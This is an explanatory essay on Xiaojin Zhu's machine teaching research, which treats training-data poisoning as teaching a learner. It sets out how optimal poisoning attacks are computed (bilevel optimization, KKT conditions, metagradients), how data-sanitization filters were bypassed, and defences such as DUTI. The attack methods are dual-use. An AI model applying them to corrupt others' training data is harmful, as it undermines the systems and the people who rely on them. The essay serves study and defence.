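# Xiaojin Zhu on machine teaching, data poisoning and trustworthy machine learning

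## Machine teaching and Xiaojin Zhu's work on it

Machine teaching is the problem of finding the best training data to lead a given learning algorithm to a given model. It is the reverse of machine learning, in which the algorithm starts with the data and has to find the model. Xiaojin (Jerry) Zhu, a computer scientist, has worked on the problem for more than a decade with two users in mind, a teacher planning lessons and an attacker who tampers with the training data for someone else's system.

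Zhu is a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2005. He lists his research interests as machine learning, particularly optimal teaching, sequential decision making and learning in games. In 2025 and 2026 he co-chaired the position-paper track of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which is for papers that argue for a view rather than report a result.

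Zhu argues that poisoning a learner's training data is, mathematically, a way of teaching it, so a helpful teacher and an attacker solve the same optimization problem with different targets. In his view, the best possible attack on a learner therefore measures what an adversary could do to it, and a defender who can compute that attack can use it to decide which parts of the data to check. On the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Machine Teaching* page, where he lists his papers on the subject, Zhu writes that machine teaching "quantifies the capability of the adversary, and offers defenses."

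### From data to model and back

To build a simple spam filter, people mark past emails as spam or legitimate, and an algorithm uses them to find a rule for sorting future mail. The marked emails are the training set, the algorithm is the learner, and the rule is the model. In a very simple case, every email has a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the rule sends any email that scores at or above a single cut-off to the junk folder. The model is then just one number, and learning means finding it.

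Suppose someone wants the filter to end up at a particular number, say 0.3. That number is the target model, and the person is the teacher, whatever their motives. The teacher can only choose the emails the filter learns from, not set the number directly.

In the slides for a talk, *Machine Teaching and its Applications* (2018), Zhu states the general problem: given a target model θ* and a learner A, find the best training set D so that A(D) ≈ θ*, where A(D) is the model that A produces from D. "Best" often means smallest, but a teacher may consider other factors, such as the effort that different examples demand of a human student. Zhu describes machine teaching as "machine learning turned upside down" in *Machine Teaching*, a short piece for the Computing Research Association.

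Microsoft also uses the term "machine teaching". According to *Microsoft wants machine teaching to be the next big AI trend*, a press item that the university excerpted, Zhu has used the term since 2013, and he and the company agree that their definitions partly overlap. From here on, the term has Zhu's meaning.

### Finding a threshold

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses the one-number model to show how much choosing the data helps. A true threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Every item below it is labeled negative and every item at or above it is labeled positive, with no errors. The learner may pick any threshold that fits all its examples. The goal is for that threshold to be within 0.001 of the true one.

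Machine learning usually works with random examples. If n examples are drawn uniformly at random from the interval, the gaps between them average about 1/n. The threshold could lie anywhere between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one, so the remaining uncertainty is about one gap wide. Shrinking that gap to 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 examples.

A learner does far better if it can choose which items to have labeled, which computer scientists call active learning. It first requests the label of the item at 0.5. If the label is positive, the threshold is in the lower half, so it next requests the label at 0.25. Each label halves the interval that could contain the threshold. After ten labels, the interval is 1/1,024 wide, just under the goal.

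A teacher who knows that the threshold is 0.3 needs two examples, a negative one at 0.2995 and a positive one at 0.3005. Any threshold that fits both lies between them, so it misses the target by at most 0.0005. To get a thousand times more precision, the teacher still needs just two examples, placed closer together.

The comparison is unequal because the teacher knows the answer, as Zhu notes beside the count of two on the slides for his 2015 paper *Machine Teaching*. The other learners have to discover the threshold, whereas the teacher only has to convey it through the positions of the two points. The count also assumes error-free labels and a learner that fits every example. An attacker rarely gets to write an entire training set, so the count doesn't apply directly to attacks on real systems.

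People don't instinctively teach this way either. In 2011, Faisal Khan, Zhu and Bilge Mutlu studied how humans teach a threshold. According to the summary on the University of Wisconsin–Madison page, the human teachers began with the clearest cases, far from the boundary.

The *teaching dimension* of a target model is the smallest number of examples that will teach it to a given learner. Zhu takes this measure from 1995 work by Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns. A support vector machine (SVM), for example, separates two classes by the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. Zhu and colleagues can teach it any such boundary, in any number of dimensions d, with only two points placed as mirror images across the boundary. By contrast, the VC dimension of these boundaries, a standard measure of how rich a family of models is and so of how much random data it takes to learn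 one, is d + 1. Other targets need more examples. A learner that estimates a bell curve in d dimensions from the average and spread of its data can learn the target from d + 1 points, arranged as the corners of a suitably scaled tetrahedron around the target's centre.

### A lesson fits one learner

All these counts depend on the teacher knowing how the student learns. The overview gives an example with straight lines through the origin, where the model is again one number, the slope. If the target slope is 1, a learner that minimizes squared error will get it from one correctly labeled example, the point x = 1, y = 1.

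A learner that uses ridge regression, which penalizes large slopes, gets too low a slope from the same point. In the version that Zhu and colleagues use, the learned slope is xy/(x² + λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1, the original point yields a slope of 1/2. The teacher has to exaggerate and present x = 1, y = 2 for the learner to arrive at exactly 1. If the teacher has guessed the penalty wrong and λ is really 2, the exaggerated point yields 2/3.

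The point (1, 2) isn't on the target line, but training on it produces the target model. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an "honest" teacher, who must label every example as the target model would, from a "lying" one, who may give any example any label. The mathematics allows both kinds of teacher, but they remark that lying to human students may raise ethical questions. Such questions don't constrain an attacker.

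Most learners also cannot detect any of this. Standard algorithms treat their training data as independent random draws from one source, which a teaching set is not. Some work in the field studies students that expect a teacher and can exploit that fact. But if teacher and student could agree on a code beforehand, such as the seventh item standing for the seventh model on a list, a single example could teach any model, and the teaching dimension would become meaningless. Theorists try to rule out such collusion, though Zhu and colleagues note that it has no generally accepted definition.

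### Why teach a model that one already has?

Early in the overview, Zhu and colleagues explain why a teacher who already knows the target model would train a learner instead of just using the model. The teacher often needs the model to be in a student's head or another party's computer, and can get it there only through data.

Their friendly example is a geologist who wants students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. She knows the correct boundaries between the classes but "cannot telepathize" them to her students, so she shows them rock samples. If she has a good cognitive model of how students generalize from samples, she can compute which ones to pick. That condition is hard to meet, because the student's learning algorithm is no longer a formula that anyone can look up.

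Machine teaching can also be hostile, as when an attacker targets a spam filter that keeps adjusting its threshold as legitimate mail changes. An attacker who knows the filter's algorithm can send it emails designed to move the threshold so that certain spam gets through. This is data poisoning, which means changing training data so that the learner produces a model useful to the attacker. In machine teaching terms, the attacker is the teacher and the filter is the student.

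Zhu and colleagues also compare teaching to sending a coded message. The target model is the message, the learning algorithm is a decoder that the sender can't alter, and the training sets are the available code words. Many training sets may decode to the same model, and the teacher picks the one that takes the least effort. In the 2018 talk, Zhu answered the "why bother" question with a mock dictionary entry for "teaching" that starts with education, moves to controlling, shaping and persuasion, and ends with attacking and poisoning.

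### How the work developed

The dates of Zhu's papers and talks suggest that he considered education and security together from early in his work on machine teaching. His 2013 paper *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* framed teaching as an optimization that balances the learner's future errors against the teacher's effort. In 2014, according to his University of Wisconsin–Madison list of talks, he presented "Machine Teaching: Frenemy of Machine Learning" at four universities. The abstract in Oregon State University's announcement, *Machine Teaching*, compares an attacker with an educator, since both can reach the learner only through its training data. That summer he also gave a keynote in Beijing on optimal training-set attacks.

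The use of machine teaching in education got the publicity. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, used a Socratic dialogue to present machine teaching as a way to improve schooling and personnel training. The paper won a "Blue Sky Ideas" prize at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In a University of Wisconsin–Madison news article, *Machine teaching holds the power to illuminate human learning* (2015), he described the hope in lay terms: "Can five really good questions teach the material, rather than 20?" At the same AAAI conference, Shike Mei and Zhu published *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015), which applied machine teaching to computing the best attack on a learner. The slides for the education paper list data poisoning among the open problems.

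In January 2018, Zhu published an overview of the field with Adish Singla, Sandra Zilles and Anna Rafferty. It arranged machine teaching along several dimensions, one of which runs from "angelic" to "adversarial" according to the teacher's intention. A second overview, *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu 2018), followed in November. It treats attacks as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time. The model is the state of the system, and the training data are the inputs that steer it. Zhu mentions "in passing" that the same view covers machine teaching and personalized education.

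Zhu then turned to systems that make a sequence of decisions. At the AdvML'19 workshop in 2019, he spoke about attacks on these systems, arguing that supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) doesn't cover all of machine learning's uses or weaknesses. In his 2020 keynote, *Introduction to Adversarial ML*, he added game theory to control theory for settings in which the parties are rational agents with their own interests. He later helped organize a tutorial on attacks and defences for learning agents, both alone and in groups (Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, 2022). In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (May 2024), he described a "looming" future of many AI agents from different vendors, with "no more central control", and asked whether an adversary could rig the games they play with one another.

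### Statements beyond the technical work

Nearly everything Zhu has said publicly about these questions is in technical papers or talks to researchers. He has spoken to wider audiences, but mostly about other things. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison article *Computer Sciences Faculty Jerry Zhu Guides UW-Madison's RISE-AI Initiative*, from around the start of 2025, he discusses the university's plan to hire up to 50 faculty members connected with AI. "We are a listening device," he says of his role. He talks about hiring and collaboration across departments, but not about AI safety. In July 2023 he led a campus webinar about research at the university and the need for more computing power, according to the organizers' account in the university's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence @ UW–Madison* (2023).

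The one exception is a few slides in *Of Parrots and Monkeys* (Zhu, 2023), a talk later that month in which he explained ChatGPT to writing teachers and described how it produced text as "sampling, not reasoning". One slide has the question "Will AI kill me?" The next has "Improbable" above "Sentient AI", and the one after that begins "but…" and adds "Dual use", with a reference to a 2022 paper on AI drug discovery. He seems to have meant that a murderous sentient machine is unlikely and that people's misuse of AI is the more realistic worry, but this is a guess from a few words on the slides, without what he said aloud. "Dual use" refers to drug-discovery software, and he doesn't connect it with machine teaching.

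A search of Zhu's papers, slides, talk list and university coverage found no developed position on catastrophic risk, and no position at all on regulation or on aligning language models with what people intend. He may have given one elsewhere, but until it is found, any lesson for those debates is an inference from his technical work and shouldn't be attributed to him.

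## The claim that teaching and attacking are the same optimization problem

In his 2013 paper on Bayesian learners, Zhu named an adversary as one possible teacher and wrote that optimal teaching "quantifies the power and limits of such adversaries." His later papers give a formula for a lesson that becomes a formula for an attack when its inputs change.

### One formula, two readings

In the 2018 overview, Zhu and colleagues write the general machine teaching problem as:

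minimize TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D), subject to θ̂ = MachineLearning(D)

D is the training data, and θ̂ is the model the learner produces from it. The teaching risk measures how far that model falls short of what the teacher wants, for example by its distance from a target model θ* or its error on a test. The teaching cost can be the number of examples or the effort they demand of a student. The weight η sets the importance of cost relative to risk. The part after "subject to" means that the teacher can choose the data but not how the learner turns it into a model.

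Most learners find their model by solving an optimization problem, such as fitting the data closely while keeping the model simple. The teacher's optimization problem then contains the learner's, which makes it bilevel.

For data poisoning, the overview has:

minimize ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ + η‖δ‖, subject to θ̂ = A(D + δ)

In an attack, θ* is a model that harms the victim, and the risk is the distance between the learned model and θ*. D is the victim's existing data, δ is the attacker's change to it, and A is the victim's learning algorithm. The cost is the size of the change, because small changes are harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues call this "a special case of machine teaching."

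The idea had appeared three years earlier in Mei and Zhu's (2015) *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, which described a "direct mapping from teacher to attacker." Their attacker minimizes the sum of a risk and an effort, as does the teacher in Zhu's slides for the education paper at the same conference. Earlier methods for computing the best lesson covered only a few kinds of learner, and Mei and Zhu present their method for computing attacks as a way to extend machine teaching to many more.

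The overview sorts teaching problems along eight dimensions, and the teacher's intention, from "angelic" to "adversarial", is only one of them. Other researchers have adopted the framing. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, lists data poisoning and computer tutoring as applications of the same bilevel problem, but its formulation comes from Zhu's papers, so the survey isn't independent support for it.

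### The same arithmetic for friend and foe

The equivalence is easy to check in the earlier ridge regression example, where the true slope and the penalty weight are both 1. Given one data point (x, y), the learner picks the slope θ = xy/(x² + 1), which minimizes (θx − y)² + θ².

At x = 1, the learned slope is y/2, so the teacher who wanted a slope of 1 had to supply y = 2. An attacker who wants a slope of −1 must supply y = −2, which solves the same equation for a different target.

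The penalty for changing data also works the same way for the teacher and the attacker. Suppose the learner already has the true point (1, 1), which gives a slope of 1/2, and either party incurs a penalty of η for each unit of change to the label. The teacher has to raise the label by 1, and the attacker has to lower it by 3. Each unit moves the slope by 1/2, so both should move the slope all the way to their target if η is below 1/2 and leave the label unchanged if η is above 1/2.

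The true label at x = 1 is 1, so the friendly teacher also gives a false label. For security, this means that a false label doesn't prove there is an attacker.

Correct labels don't prove that whoever chose the data is friendly, either. A correctly labeled point at x gives a learned slope of x²/(x² + 1). The point (0.1, 0.1) yields a slope of about 0.01, which would suit an attacker who wants the learner to miss the trend. The point (100, 100) yields 0.9999, so a friendly teacher who may place points that far out has little need for false labels. Correct labels do restrict an attacker who wants a slope of −1, since no correctly labeled point can give this learner a negative slope.

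"Honest" in the overview's sense is also weaker than truthful. It only requires labels that match the target model, so an attacker with a false target can be honest while giving false labels. A teacher may lose nothing by being honest in this sense. *Optimal Teaching for Online Perceptrons* (2016), which Zhu co-wrote with Zhang, Ohannessian and others, starts from a teacher preparing a lecture and a hacker writing poisonous text for the chatbot Tay, and treats both as the same task. The learner in the paper is a perceptron, which stores a list of weights whose direction sets the boundary between two classes. It changes the weights only when it gets an example wrong.

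Suppose a perceptron's weights are (1, 0) and the teacher wants them to be (0, 1). The teacher shows it the example (−1, 1) with the label +1, which is correct under the target weights. The current weights misclassify the example, so the perceptron adds it to them and gets (0, 1). Zhang and colleagues prove that one correctly labeled example is always enough to teach a new boundary if the teacher knows the learner's starting weights and step size.

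### How to compute the best data

For ridge regression with one training point, the teacher's problem has a one-line solution. For most learners, the teacher has to search for a data set, and trying them one by one takes far too long. Mei and Zhu instead calculate which way to change the data to bring the learner closer to the teacher's goal.

Their first step removes the inner optimization problem. If the learner's objective is convex (bowl-shaped), the best model is at the bottom, where the gradient is zero. For the ridge learner, this condition is x(θx − y) + θ = 0. Learners with extra constraints, such as support vector machines, need a few more equations. Together, these equations are called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Replacing the learner's problem with the KKT conditions leaves an ordinary optimization problem with equations as constraints.

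The next step is to find out how the model moves when the data change. Often nobody can solve the equations for the model, as with logistic regression, a common method of classification. But the implicit function theorem gives the rate of change anyway. If the condition is f(D, θ) = 0, then:

∂θ/∂D = −(∂f/∂θ)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂D

For the ridge learner, ∂f/∂θ is x² + 1 and ∂f/∂y is −x. Raising the label by one unit therefore moves the slope by x/(x² + 1), which is 1/2 at x = 1, as before. Using this rate, the teacher or attacker can change the data slightly to lower risk plus cost, bring the data back within the permitted range if necessary, retrain the learner, and repeat.

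The method requires a convex learner, an invertible matrix ∂f/∂θ, and changes that can be made gradually, such as raising a measured value. Class labels jump from one value to another, so Mei and Zhu leave changes to them for later work. In his 2018 talk, Zhu handles labels by letting each one be a mixture of classes during the calculation.

The general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. According to Zhu and colleagues, even simple teaching problems include subset sum, the problem of picking numbers from a list to reach an exact total. This difficulty gives a victim little protection, because an attacker needs to solve only one case, and an approximate answer may do enough damage.

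Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so the guarantees behind the KKT method don't apply. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes attacks that approximate the inner problem with a few steps of training. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues instead calculated gradients through entire training runs. They used the technique to help and to harm a model, and their results are the best outside support for Zhu's claim.

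To help a model, Engstrom and colleagues adjusted how often each training example appeared, in the direction that lowered the model's error on a chosen task. Gemma-2B, a small language model, scored 42.5% on a test of general knowledge after training on the selected data, compared with 41.2% after training on all of it. To harm an image classifier, they altered 1,000 of its 40,000 training images in the direction that raised its error. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same limits.

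The helpful and harmful uses follow the same kind of gradient in opposite directions. However, the researchers computed the attack against a learner they had modified to make the gradients more reliable, which a real attacker usually can't do. When they trained an unmodified version on the same poisoned images, its accuracy fell less, from 92.8% to 82.6%.

### Steering a learner one example at a time

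The general formula treats the training set as a single choice. Some learners, like the perceptron, update after every example, and then the effect of an example depends on what came before. Zhu's 2018 control paper covers them with a standard formula from control theory:

minimize g_T(w_T) + Σ g_t(w_t, u_t), subject to w_{t+1} = f(w_t, u_t)

The state w_t is the model after t examples, and the input u_t is the next example. The learning rule f turns the old model and the new example into the next model. Each example has a cost g_t, such as the size of the attacker's change to it. The final cost g_T measures how far the last model is from the goal. If the attacker will accept only one exact model, g_T is infinite for every other model.

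Control theory adds planning. A greedy attacker always picks the example that immediately brings the model closest to the target, but may need more examples overall than an attacker who plans the whole sequence. Zhu (2019) compares the two approaches in his slides *Adversarial Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, using a learner that updates by gradient descent. He also quotes his collaborator Stephen Wright: "One-step control is not control." When a learner trains on all its data at once, there is only one step to plan, so control theory has little to offer.

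Zhu also applies the framework to a defence. In a test-time attack, the attacker slightly alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Adversarial training defends against this by repeatedly finding such inputs, adding them to the training set with the correct labels, and updating the model. Zhu compares this to poisoning because "the defender uses data to modify the learned model." The defender's final cost is high if the model's decision boundary is too close to the original training examples, and each added example has a cost of 1. A defender can therefore also be a teacher in this sense, although the usual procedure is a rule of thumb and nobody has shown that it finds the best possible examples.

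In the paper, Zhu writes that a unified description doesn't automatically produce efficient solutions, because real learning rules are complicated and an attacker may not know them fully. The framework also assumes that the costs of separate actions add up, and it mostly leaves out opponents who respond to each other. In the 2019 talk, Zhu called it a "good conceptual framework" but added that this "doesn't mean easy to compute."

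One defence that Zhu suggests is to limit how much control an adversary has over the learner. The ridge example shows that this can also restrict a teacher. If the penalty weight rises from 1 to 9, the learned slope at x = 1 falls from y/2 to y/10. An attacker who wants a slope of −1 then needs a label of −10 instead of −2, and a teacher who wants a slope of 1 needs a label of 10 instead of 2. The true point (1, 1) yields a slope of only 0.1. To limit the attacker without weakening ordinary learning, a defender has to know something about where the data came from.

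### Where teachers and attackers differ

The single-point example makes attacking look too easy because the attacker supplies all the data. Suppose the ridge learner, with its penalty weight back at 1, already has 100 true points at (1, 1), and each party may add one more at x = 1. The learned slope is then (100 + y)/102. The teacher still needs y = 2 to reach a slope of 1, while the attacker needs y = −202 to reach −1. Both do the same calculation, but the existing data already put the slope close to the teacher's target and far from the attacker's.

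A label of −202 among a hundred labels of 1 would also be easy to notice. Teachers usually have no reason to hide what they're doing, and their main cost is the students' time. For an attacker, the cost represents the risk of getting caught, which can rule out data that would be good for teaching. For instance, Zhang and colleagues show that a teacher who doesn't know the perceptron's starting weights can use three examples to get as close to the target as the teacher likes, but getting closer requires larger examples. With starting weights of length at most 1 and a step size of 1, their method for an error of 0.01 begins with an example of length 200. They call the construction "somewhat extreme" and leave open how limits on size would change the answer.

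Teaching also differs from attacking in how the learner should react if it expects a teacher. The ridge teacher who assumed a penalty weight of 1 when the true weight was 2 left the learner with a slope of 2/3 instead of 1. In the overview's discussion of student awareness, a learner that knows about this mistake can work out that the teacher meant a slope of 1 and use that. Theorists also study teachers and students who share a ranking of possible models. The teacher then only has to rule out the models ranked above the target, which can take fewer examples.

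The same cooperation would help an attacker. If an attacker makes the same mistake and supplies (1, −2), a learner that fits the data as given gets a slope of −2/3, but one that works out the intended slope gets −1, as the attacker wanted. A learner that expects an attacker should resist the data, for example by looking for signs of tampering. So although a teacher and an attacker differ only in their target when the learner is passive, a learner that acts on the supplier's intent needs to tell them apart.

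The problem is no longer a single optimization once a defender responds to the attack. On the last of Zhu's January 2018 slides, an attacker uses the formula to find the smallest change to the data that gets one chosen item misclassified. A defender then uses the same formula to find the smallest change that corrects the classification. Zhu asks when this would restore the original data but gives no answer on the slide.

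### Knowing the learner

Teachers and attackers both need to know how the learner learns. Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the algorithm, which they call "a strong assumption". A teacher with partial knowledge can sometimes find out more by querying the learner. For example, a teacher who gives the ridge learner the point (1, 2) and gets back a prediction of 2/3 at x = 1 can deduce that the penalty weight is 2. An attacker can do the same if the victim's system answers queries.

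A lesson that suits one learner may not suit another. Suppose two students have penalty weights of 1 and 2, and both learn from a single point (1, y). Their slopes will be y/2 and y/3, so they can't both reach the target slope of 1. Setting y = 2.4 minimizes the larger of the two errors, giving slopes of 1.2 and 0.8. Zhu and colleagues discuss this as a problem of classroom teaching, but an attacker who doesn't know which of several algorithms the victim uses faces the same problem.

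When the learner is a person, a psychological theory stands in for the learning algorithm, and that theory may be wrong. Zhu wrote in his 2015 slides that a "good enough" theory is fine, and the three experiments in his January 2018 slides tested this. In each, a computer found the best training examples for a model of human learning, and people then trained on them.

In the first experiment, from Patil, Zhu and colleagues' *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (2014), participants learned to sort items along a line into two classes, with the boundary in the middle. Some trained on a set computed on the assumption that learners decide by recalling a few examples from memory, and others trained on random examples. The first group got 72.5% of test items right and the second got 69.8%, a statistically significant difference.

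In the second, Ayon Sen and colleagues taught people to match two kinds of picture of the same molecules, using a neural network as the model of the student. The error rate was 25.1% with the computed set and 28.6% with random examples. An expert's selection was only slightly better than random, at 28.1%. The advantage of the computed set was again statistically significant.

The third experiment, by Robert Nosofsky and Craig Sanders, used the Generalized Context Model, a well-known theory of how people form categories. This time, though, the computed set led to 69.3% accuracy, better than the 67.2% from random examples but worse than the 71.2% from a set chosen simply for coverage. According to the slide, the experts were revising the model.

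Zhu calls this kind of experiment "hedging", since either people learn better or researchers find out that their theory needs work. A failed prediction is useful in psychology, but a school needs the lesson to work. The two successes show that an imperfect theory can be good enough, though the gains were small. The third result shows that a lesson optimal for the assumed student can teach real students less well than a simpler one. An attacker on software is often better placed than a teacher, because many systems use published algorithms that the attacker can run and test. Zhu described machine teaching as "conceptually easy, but quite challenging to implement in the real world" in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Machine teaching research unites computer sciences, psychology*.

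Teaching and attacking are the same problem in mathematical form, so better methods for computing lessons can also compute attacks. If a model takes at least ten examples to teach, an attacker who writes the whole training set also needs at least ten to make the learner adopt that model. But the shared form doesn't make the two tasks equally hard, and a learner can't use it to decide whether to trust whoever supplied the data.

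## Optimal attacks as a worst-case test of training-data security

A defender who can't tell who supplied the training data, or why, can still ask how much damage the worst possible supplier could do. Zhu answers this by computing the optimal attack, which reaches the attacker's goal with the least effort.

A company might test its spam filter by slipping some mislabeled emails into the training set. If the filter still works, the company has learned only that this attack fails. A cleverer attacker might succeed with fewer emails. But if the company knew that no attack could succeed with fewer than 500 altered emails, that limit would apply to every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. The company could then compare 500 with the number of emails that outsiders can alter.

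A figure like this provides the measure of an adversary that Zhu promises on his University of Wisconsin–Madison page. Mei and Zhu call designing defences their "ultimate goal" and argue that a defender must first describe attacks mathematically, whereas earlier researchers had mostly relied on rules of thumb.

The reasoning only works if no successful attack has a lower cost. An attack that succeeds at a cost of 500 shows that 500 is enough, but showing that 499 isn't requires a proof. Zhu made this distinction in the abstract of a 2018 talk, *How to Poison Linear Regression*, in which he promised poisoning that is "feasible — and sometimes optimal".

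### Two attacks and their naive rivals

Mei and Zhu tried their method on three public datasets, with invented goals for the attacker. One dataset describes 1,600 wines by 11 measurements, such as alcohol content, and a quality score. The learner is an SVM that separates good wines from the rest. The attacker wants alcohol to look like the only measurement that matters for quality, and may change the measurements but not the quality labels. The penalty for changing the data depends on the sum of the squared changes.

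The computed attack brought the learner to the target model with an attacker effort of 370. Mei and Zhu compared it with a naive attack that moves each wine separately to the nearest point where the target model would classify it correctly with some margin. The naive attack also reached the target, but with an effort of 515.

The second dataset has 4,601 emails and a filter based on logistic regression. The attacker wants the filter to ignore the word "credit", which helps it recognize spam. The obvious way is to delete the word from every email, which takes an effort of 390. The computed attack takes an effort of 232. It makes "credit" rarer in spam and more common in legitimate mail until the filter gives the word no weight.

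A defender who relied on the naive attacks would have overestimated the cost of an attack by 39% for the wines and 68% for the emails. Mei and Zhu proved the attack problem convex only for the SVM, so their search may have missed the true minimum for the spam filter, and the cost they found there may still be too high.

Both attackers could also edit any item in the victim's training set. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), Lu, Kamath and Yu consider this less realistic than adding new items, because it assumes the attacker has already broken into the database.

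### Hiding a warming trend

The third dataset shows how much the "worst case" depends on how the attacker's effort is measured. It records how many days Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the record has a slope of about −0.1 days per year, which indicates warming. The attacker wants to hide the trend by raising the slope to 0 and can change the count for any year.

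Mei and Zhu computed the best attack for two measures of cost. If the cost is the sum of the squared changes, the attack tilts the whole record slightly. If it is the sum of the absolute changes, the attack changes only the last year, by a lot. They plot both attacks without stating the sizes of the changes, but these follow from the formula for the slope of a fitted line:

slope = Σ (year − 1950) × days / Σ (year − 1950)²

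The bottom sum is 85,850. To raise the slope by 0.1, the attacker's changes, each multiplied by (year − 1950), must add up to 8,585. With squared cost, the best attack changes each year by 0.1 × (year − 1950) days, which removes 5 days from 1900, leaves 1950 unchanged and adds 5 days to 2000. With absolute cost, the best attack changes only a year at one end of the record, where each day changes the slope most. That takes 8,585/50, or about 172 days.

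| Cost the attacker minimizes | Years changed | Largest change | Sum of absolute changes | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 100 | 5 days | 255 days | about 860 |
| Absolute | 1 | about 172 days | about 172 days | about 29,500 |

Each attack is optimal by one measure and poor by the other. A defender would easily notice a winter with an extra 172 days of ice, but a change of 5 days in either direction is hard to distinguish from ordinary weather. An attacker who fears discovery would therefore choose the small changes, even though they add up to more days. In his control paper, Zhu calls the cost "domain dependent", so the least cost is meaningful only after someone who knows the application has chosen how to measure it.

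### Where to look

Mei and Zhu suggest using the computed attack to direct human analysts to the data an attacker would most likely change. In the lake example with absolute cost, these are the years at the ends of the record. In the spam filter example, they are legitimate emails that mention "credit" unusually often. Zhu and colleagues later proposed a system that would flag such data automatically.

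This could save a lot of checking, but the defender has to guess the attacker's goal and costs. An analyst who looked only for a large jump in the last few years of the lake record would miss the attack that tilts the whole record.

Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, start instead from a few examples that an expert has checked. These trusted items are too few to train a good model, but they can reveal problems in the rest of the training data. Their method, DUTI, looks for the smallest set of label changes that would make the retrained model classify the trusted items correctly while also fitting the corrected labels. An expert then reviews the items whose labels DUTI changed and decides whether they really are errors.

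This is also a bilevel problem, and Zhang and colleagues solve it with the same KKT method used for the attacks. DUTI starts with a penalty on label changes so heavy that it flags very few items. It then halves the penalty repeatedly until it has flagged more items than the expert is willing to check. The items flagged earliest go to the top of the list.

No public dataset recorded which of its labels were wrong, so Zhang and colleagues had to simulate errors. In one experiment, they used German loan decisions, which earlier researchers had found to be biased against applicants aged 25 or under. They trained a model on 620 older applicants and treated its decisions as correct. By that standard, 96 of the 340 decisions in the training set were errors. With 40 trusted items, DUTI found these errors more accurately than three other methods, one of which was given the number of errors in advance.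 It also did best on income data with a simulated bias against women.

In another experiment, a neural network labeled 400 blurred images of digits, to imitate a person with poor eyesight, and got 133 wrong. With 160 trusted items, DUTI suggested the right label for more than half of these errors in fewer than 200 attempts.

The trusted items have to be informative. In Zhang and colleagues' toy example, a fictional ministry has unfairly rejected well-educated applicants from non-magical families. Two correct decisions about applicants from magical families wouldn't expose the bias. The model can also get a trusted item wrong for reasons other than bad labels, for example because the model is too simple for the task. In that case, everything DUTI flags is a false alarm. The 2018 version could handle only thousands of training items.

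None of these errors came from an attacker trying to avoid detection. An attacker who knew the trusted items could choose poison that leaves the model's answers on them correct, and DUTI would then be unlikely to flag anything.

### Clean data and repaired data

Mei and Zhu reject one form of robust learning as a defence against poisoning. In this form, the learner receives clean training data and prepares for inputs that someone may alter later. It assumes that the alterations will stay within some distance of the original and minimizes the worst-case error. If the training data were already poisoned, the learner would take them as its starting point and guard against further changes to them, which Mei and Zhu expect would make the model "highly obtuse". They leave open how to connect this kind of learning with defences against poisoning.

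Statisticians also have methods that tolerate some bad training data. Zhang and colleagues object that these methods can't deal with systematic bias, where the wrong labels are consistent with one another.

In his January 2018 slides, Zhu left open the question of when a defender's smallest correction restores the original data. The lake record shows that the answer can depend on which cost the defender minimizes. Suppose the attacker used squared cost, and the defender somehow knows that the slope should be −0.1. If the defender also uses squared cost, the smallest correction subtracts exactly what the attacker added and recovers the original record. If the defender uses absolute cost instead, the smallest correction moves a single year by 172 days, which fixes the slope but leaves 100 of the 101 years wrong.

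A defender who knows only that the lake is warming does worse, because the smallest correction makes the slope barely negative and leaves almost all the poison in place. The defender on Zhu's slide similarly knows only the correct class of one item. A repaired model may therefore pass its test while the data remain far from their original state.

### Filters that seemed to work

The best evidence for Zhu's argument comes from outside his group. In *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021) studied filters that remove unusual items before training, such as those far from their class average or their nearest neighbours. They found that common filters defeated every existing attack they tried.

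Koh and colleagues then designed new attacks to get past the filters. Adding poisoned items equal to 3% of the clean data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. A data filter can easily catch a single odd item, but it can miss a group of similar ones because each has close neighbours and so looks normal.

The earlier attacks were therefore not worst cases for a learner with a filter. Mei and Zhu's method finds the best attack on a learner that trains on whatever it receives. A filter changes the learner and therefore the optimal attack, so a defender has to recompute the attack after adding any defence. The new attacks aren't proven optimal either, because Koh and colleagues couldn't solve the full problem exactly and used three approximations. Other attacks might do more damage.

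Koh and colleagues study attacks on linear classifiers by an attacker who knows the clean training data and the training procedure. They grant the attacker this much knowledge because, they argue, a defence should hold even against someone who has it.

They also found that a heavier penalty, as in the ridge example, can make the learner more vulnerable overall, even though it is one way to follow Zhu's advice to limit how far an outsider can steer the learner. This happens because the learner becomes less able to fit the few poisoned items, and presumably then has to shift its whole boundary to accommodate them.

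Fnu Suya, a security researcher then at the University of Maryland, argued in the abstract of a talk that researchers overestimate the threat of poisoning. He reported that even a state-of-the-art attack with strong knowledge of the victim can do only limited damage across a whole population or a subgroup, and that some kinds of data naturally resist any poisoning attack. This fits Zhu's approach, since a worst-case test should also be able to show that a learner is safe. Showing this requires theory, because the failure of one attack doesn't rule out a better one.

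### Neural networks

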